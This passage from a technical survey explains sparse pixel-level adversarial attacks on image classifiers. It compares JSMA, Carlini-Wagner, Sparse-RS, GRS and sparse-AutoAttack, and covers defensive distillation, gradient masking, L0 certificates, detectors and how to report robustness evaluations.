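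Such cases appear to have been uncommon in the searches the paper measured. The correlation between the sum and the true effect of the swap was between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 networks, but the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a single pixel was never above 0.28. At these points in the search, most of the error came from misjudging individual pixels rather than from how two pixels combined.

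If gains were nearly additive throughout a run, forward selection could work well without taking any pixel back, provided that it measured each gain instead of predicting it. But on a CIFAR-10 image, trying every remaining pixel in all eight extreme colours before each of 20 additions would take 162,320 queries. A full run of GRS takes about as much computation as 30,000 queries, if one backward pass counts as two forward passes. On this reading, revising choices helps mainly because it lets the attack use a ranking that is quick to compute but unreliable, and correct the mistakes later.

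However, the measurements are too narrow to rule out interactions as a major cause. They cover one addition combined with one removal, whereas an attack such as JSMA combines many additions. The correlation can also be high when interactions are large compared with the gain from the addition, as long as they are small compared with the effect of the removal. On the Gowal network, removing a random pixel raised the margin by 0.267 on average, while adding a low-ranked one changed it by only 0.005, so in such swaps both the sum and the true effect mostly reflect the removed pixel.

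The searches had also run for hundreds of steps and already had a full support. JSMA makes its first choice on the original image, where the paper did not test additivity. Two pixels could interact strongly there, or a few unusual pairs could decide the outcome without much effect on a correlation over sampled swaps.

### What older comparisons add

In 2019, Croce and Hein compared several attacks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using one Network in Network classifier. Any wrong label counted as a success.

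| Attack | Success rate | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| Pointwise Attack | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |

The Pointwise Attack, a black-box method, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and reduces the number of changed pixels, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Its median was 3 changed pixels, compared with 11 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both attacks undo changes rather than add them, so the direction of the search cannot explain the difference. The Pointwise Attack's 10 restarts may explain some of it.

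CornerSearch changed the fewest pixels, but it samples each combination separately, so its success does not show that swaps help. It also tests every one-pixel change before combining any, which JSMA never does.

PGD0, the attack in these experiments that most clearly revises its choice of pixels, had mixed results. On MNIST it was the strongest attack for budgets of four pixels or more. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a budget of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of the images, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch and 49.4% for SparseFool, which minimises the L1 distance as a substitute for the pixel count.

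Results for the same attack also vary widely between papers. In Croce and Hein's MNIST test, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack succeeded on 87.9% of the images and changed 46.04 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% success and an average of 8.5 pixels for the easiest target. The average pixel counts differ about fivefold. The two tests used different networks and implementations, but the attack's ability to undo a pixel choice was the same in both.

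## What does a failed sparse attack show about a model?

A failed sparse attack shows that one search, with particular settings and a limited amount of computation, found no adversarial example. The model may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Even a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the number of pixels needed. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, because it fails on images that a better attack would break and changes more pixels than necessary when it succeeds.

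### Measuring hardness with JSMA

The original work on JSMA uses the attack to measure how hard it is to turn digit $s$ into digit $t$. The measurement runs JSMA under nine caps on the percentage of pixels it may change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. If $\tau_k$ is the success rate under cap $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the average percentage of pixels changed, the hardness is

$$H(s,t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{8} (\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)\,\frac{\varepsilon_{k+1} + \varepsilon_k}{2}.$$

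Suppose JSMA succeeds in 40% of runs under one cap, changing 2% of the pixels on average, and in 90% under the next cap, changing 4%. This step adds 1.5 to the hardness, which is the rise in success rate (0.5) times the average of the two pixel percentages (3). A better attack with the same success rates and half as many changed pixels would add only 0.75 for the same network.

If an attack always fails, its success rate never rises, so every term in the formula is zero and the hardness is 0, the lowest possible value. The formula therefore gives a sensible ranking only when the attack succeeds in most runs under the loosest cap.

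Some of the measured hardness may also come from JSMA changing pixels in only one direction. When JSMA brightened pixels, the digit 1 was among the hardest targets. Carlini and Wagner found that their MNIST network labels an all-black image as a 1. On a network like that, an attack could reach a 1 by erasing strokes, which JSMA cannot do when it only brightens pixels.

The same work proposes a second measure, the adversarial distance, which does not require a full attack. It is 1 minus the share of entries in JSMA's first saliency map that are above zero. A network's robustness is the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets. This measure relies on JSMA's score, so it fails where the score fails. If all the derivatives are zero, as can happen with defensive distillation, no entry is above zero and the distance takes its maximum value of 1.

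### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a way of training a network to resist adversarial examples. It adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. When the second network classifies new images, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

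Early tests suggested the defence worked very well. It reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%. Raising the temperature consistently made the defence more effective. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced these failures to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times as large. At a temperature of 1, the softmax no longer scales them down. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

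Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the other class's. The other class then has a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation raises the gap to 500, that probability falls to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero.

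JSMA failed in two ways, depending on which outputs it used:

- **Probabilities (JSMA-F).** When the derivatives are all zero, no pair of pixels meets JSMA's conditions. The attack cannot make even its first choice, so an inability to reverse choices is not what stops it.
- **Logits (JSMA-Z).** These gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner blame the equal weight that JSMA gives to every competing class. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, but it can still make JSMA reject a useful pixel. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw.

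The explanation for JSMA-Z is incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 would also multiply JSMA's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100. This wouldn't change their signs or the ranking of the pixel pairs, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. Distillation must therefore also have changed how the logits vary relative to each other.

Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack succeeded in every run against the distilled networks. The table gives the average number of pixels it changed.

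| Target label | MNIST: ordinary | MNIST: distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Hardest | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |

With a random target class, distillation raised the average number of changed pixels by only three on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. This small increase may not mean that distilled networks are more robust, since the attack may be worse at finding the smallest set of pixels to change on those networks.

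The Carlini-Wagner attack also makes irreversible choices. It succeeded because it compares the target's logit with only the highest competing logit, so it has a usable gradient and ignores irrelevant classes.

Repairing a failed attack is not always this simple. The fast gradient sign method, an early L-infinity attack, still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by the temperature before the softmax, which should have restored the missing gradients. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also recommend creating high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the defended one, which does not require the defended network's gradients. Such examples fooled the distilled networks too.

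### Two networks trained against sPGD

A more recent case involves two CIFAR-10 networks, sAT and sTRADES. Both come from adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. The sPGD attack generated these examples by changing at most 120 pixels per image. sTRADES uses a variant called TRADES, which balances robustness against accuracy on ordinary images.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests both networks with a budget of only 20 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy after each attack on 2,000 test images.

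| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| sPGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |

The first five attacks agree closely, each leaving sAT with about three quarters of the images classified correctly, but Sparse-RS, which makes random swaps and uses no gradient, leaves only 35.2%. An evaluator who ran only the first five would probably accept the higher figure. Their agreement is misleading because all five rely on the gradient to choose pixels, so they share a weakness.

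Irreversible choices cannot explain this failure either. GreedyPixel works through a fixed list of pixels, while σ-zero, PGD0 and both versions of sPGD can drop a pixel and bring it back later. Yet all four did slightly worse than GreedyPixel on sAT, and only unprojected sPGD beat it on sTRADES.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradient gives an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples exist. It occurs in distilled networks, where the gradient of the probabilities vanishes, and in networks trained with sAT or sTRADES, where the gradient points towards the wrong pixels.

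In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the rank correlation between the gradient's predicted effect of adding a pixel and the true effect was −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES, so pixels with better predictions tended to be worse. Choosing a colour by the gradient gave the best of the eight extreme colours 13% of the time on sAT and 11% on sTRADES, about as often as choosing at random would.

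Training against sPGD may have caused this. Training can lower a network's loss by making the network harder to fool or by giving sPGD misleading gradients. sPGD fails in both cases, so its failure doesn't show which one happened. The networks may also have gained some real robustness. Sparse-RS left far more images unbroken on sTRADES than on any other CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, but the share left unbroken is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

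GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points on sTRADES even though GRS draws its proposals from the same misleading gradient, and this result remains unexplained. Removing any one of several gradient-based parts from a version of GRS made the attack weaker. The correlations cover only single changes at one stage of the search, so they may miss some way the gradient still helps.

### Combining attacks in sparse-AutoAttack

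Evaluators guard against masking by combining attacks that fail for different reasons. The current standard for pixel budgets is sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong, Huang and Liu introduced in 2024. It runs sPGD with a projected gradient, sPGD with an unprojected gradient, and Sparse-RS. An image counts as broken if any of the three breaks it.

No attack in the ensemble is best on every network. On sAT, Sparse-RS alone did as well as the whole ensemble. But on XCiT-S12, a transformer that classifies ImageNet images, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images correctly classified when it could change up to 50 pixels, while projected sPGD left 30.5% and the ensemble left 28.4%.

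The ensemble takes up to the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes per image. Each of its two 10,000-step sPGD runs takes as much compute as 30,000 forward passes, the same as a GRS run, and Sparse-RS adds 10,000 queries. Later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to break, but this saves little compute on a robust network.

The following times are for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, assuming that both versions of sPGD take equally long and that every member runs on every image.

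| | Forward passes per image, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 70,000 | 527 to 699 seconds |
| GRS | 30,000 | 138 to 166 seconds |

Even this ensemble misses many adversarial examples. On sTRADES, it left 61.3% of the 2,000 images unbroken. GRS broke 100 of these, so 56.3% withstood both attacks. But GRS also missed 33 images that the ensemble broke.

### Guarantees from the other side

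A certificate proves that no change of up to $k$ pixels can alter a classifier's output on an image. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains after the best attack. If these are 30% and 58%, then 28% of the images survived the attack but have no certificate, and whether they are robust is unknown.

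Levine and Feizi proposed randomized ablation in 2020 as a way to obtain L0 certificates. It classifies many copies of an image, each showing only $m$ randomly chosen pixels, and returns the class predicted most often.

If an attacker changes $k$ of the image's $N$ pixels, only copies that show at least one changed pixel can vote differently. The probability that a copy does so is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-k}{m} \bigg/ \binom{N}{m}.$$

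No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes, so the correct class is certain to win if its share on the original image exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. The guarantee covers every possible colour because it doesn't depend on what the changed pixels look like. In practice, one estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose each copy of a 32 by 32 image shows 50 of its 1,024 pixels. With five changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 22.2%, so the correct class needs more than 72.2% of the votes. With 20 changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 63.6% and no share is large enough. To certify an image against 20 changed pixels with this rule, each copy can show at most 34 pixels, and at 34 the correct class needs more than 99.4% of the votes. Showing only 20 pixels lowers the requirement to 82.9%, but the network has to classify the image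 from 2% of its pixels.

Jia and colleagues later developed nearly tight L0 certificates for top-$k$ predictions, where the aim is to keep the correct label among a classifier's $k$ highest-ranked classes. This is easier than keeping the label in first place, so the two kinds of certified accuracy are not directly comparable.

A randomized-ablation certificate applies only to the classifier that votes over partly hidden copies of an image. It cannot show whether a failed attack on an ordinary network, which sees the whole image, missed an adversarial example.

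An exact verifier can work directly on an ordinary network. It takes a set of pixels, lets each one have any colour, and tries to prove that the margin stays positive. Checking every set soon becomes impossible as the sets grow, which is why Ruan and colleagues stopped at three pixels on small digit images.

Proving larger sets of pixels safe can reduce the work. If no recolouring of ten particular pixels changes the label, then all 45 pairs among them are safe too. Covering all 523,776 pairs in a 32 by 32 image would then take at least 11,640 proofs instead of one per pair. Covering every group of five pixels would take at least 37 billion sets of ten or 4.4 million sets of 50. But larger sets are harder to prove safe, and a set of 50 can't be proved safe if recolouring its pixels can change the label.

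A failed proof is also inconclusive if the verifier uses approximate bounds, because the bounds may be too loose to show that a robust network is robust. Proving that the network is not robust requires an adversarial example.

### Detecting sparse attacks

A defender can also try to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Sparse attacks are good candidates for detection because they make a few large changes, often to isolated pixels.

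A detector called AEPECKER, which Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, introduced, relies on this pattern. It works in three steps:

1. Mark colour values that are extremely low or high. Ignore bright pixels that look natural, such as sky, and large connected regions.
2. Fill in the marked values from their surroundings, a technique called inpainting.
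3. Compare the original with the repaired image, using a network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones.

On CIFAR-10, AEPECKER detected 98.4% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and 99.5% of those from JSMA, and it wrongly flagged 2.0% of ordinary images. A version trained only on JSMA examples still detected 99.4% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. With the best thresholds for each attack, classifying the repaired images gave the correct label for 87.3% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and 96.1% of the JSMA examples.

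These tests used equal numbers of altered and ordinary images. If only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, a 2.0% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each real detection.

The detection rates also come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Zuo and colleagues therefore tried to evade their own detector on 100 images. They applied the inpainting step during the Carlini-Wagner attack and checked whether the repaired image still fooled the classifier. If it didn't, they ran the optimiser again, up to ten times. Only 7% of the attempts evaded detection. They report that a similar procedure had defeated feature squeezing, an earlier detection method, every time.

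This is encouraging but limited evidence. With 100 images, the true evasion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. More importantly, the attack did not optimise against the detector. Zuo and colleagues leave adding the detector to the attack's loss function for future work. Their attack also tried to change as few pixels as possible. An attacker who changed more pixels, each by a moderate amount, might avoid the extreme colours that AEPECKER looks for.

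Other detectors examine batches of images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch has the same statistical properties as a set of clean images, which lets it control the false-alarm rate. It reports near-perfect detection with batches of only ten images and a perturbation size of 4/255, and it also tests an adaptive attack. But sparse attacks can switch a pixel from black to white, a far larger change than 4/255, so these results are weak evidence about them.

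### What an evaluation should report

A report of an L0 result needs to state whether it counts pixels or colour channels, whether the attack was targeted, and how many images the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is usually calculated over all test images, while a success rate may be calculated over only those the model first classified correctly. An average pixel count needs to be reported with the success rate, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images can have a low average.

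**A range of budgets.** A single budget can hide a failing attack. These results for sAT come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*:

| Pixel budget | Robust accuracy, projected sPGD | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

The gap between the two attacks grows from 7.4 points at five pixels to 52.5 at 30. Even without that comparison, the nearly flat sPGD results suggest that the attack may be stuck. Accuracy must eventually fall to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker who could change every pixel could replace the image with one from another class.

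A report of a failed attack should give the number of steps, queries and restarts, and show whether more of them would break more images. On sTRADES, one run of 10,000 steps with an earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken. Adding a second run from a different random start lowered this to 55.8%, and a single run of 23,000 steps left 55.3%, so 58.0% was not close to the lowest figure the attack could reach.

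An evaluation should include at least one attack that uses the gradient and one that doesn't. If the defence includes a detector or a repair step, the attacker should know about it and optimise against it. Attack settings should be tuned on images outside the test set.

Evaluators should save the altered images, rerun the classifier on them, and check that they respect the pixel budget and the legal colour range. They should also publish which images each attack broke, because attacks with similar success rates can break different images. On sAT, sparse-AutoAttack left 35.2% of images unbroken and GRS left 34.8%, but only 31.9% survived both attacks.
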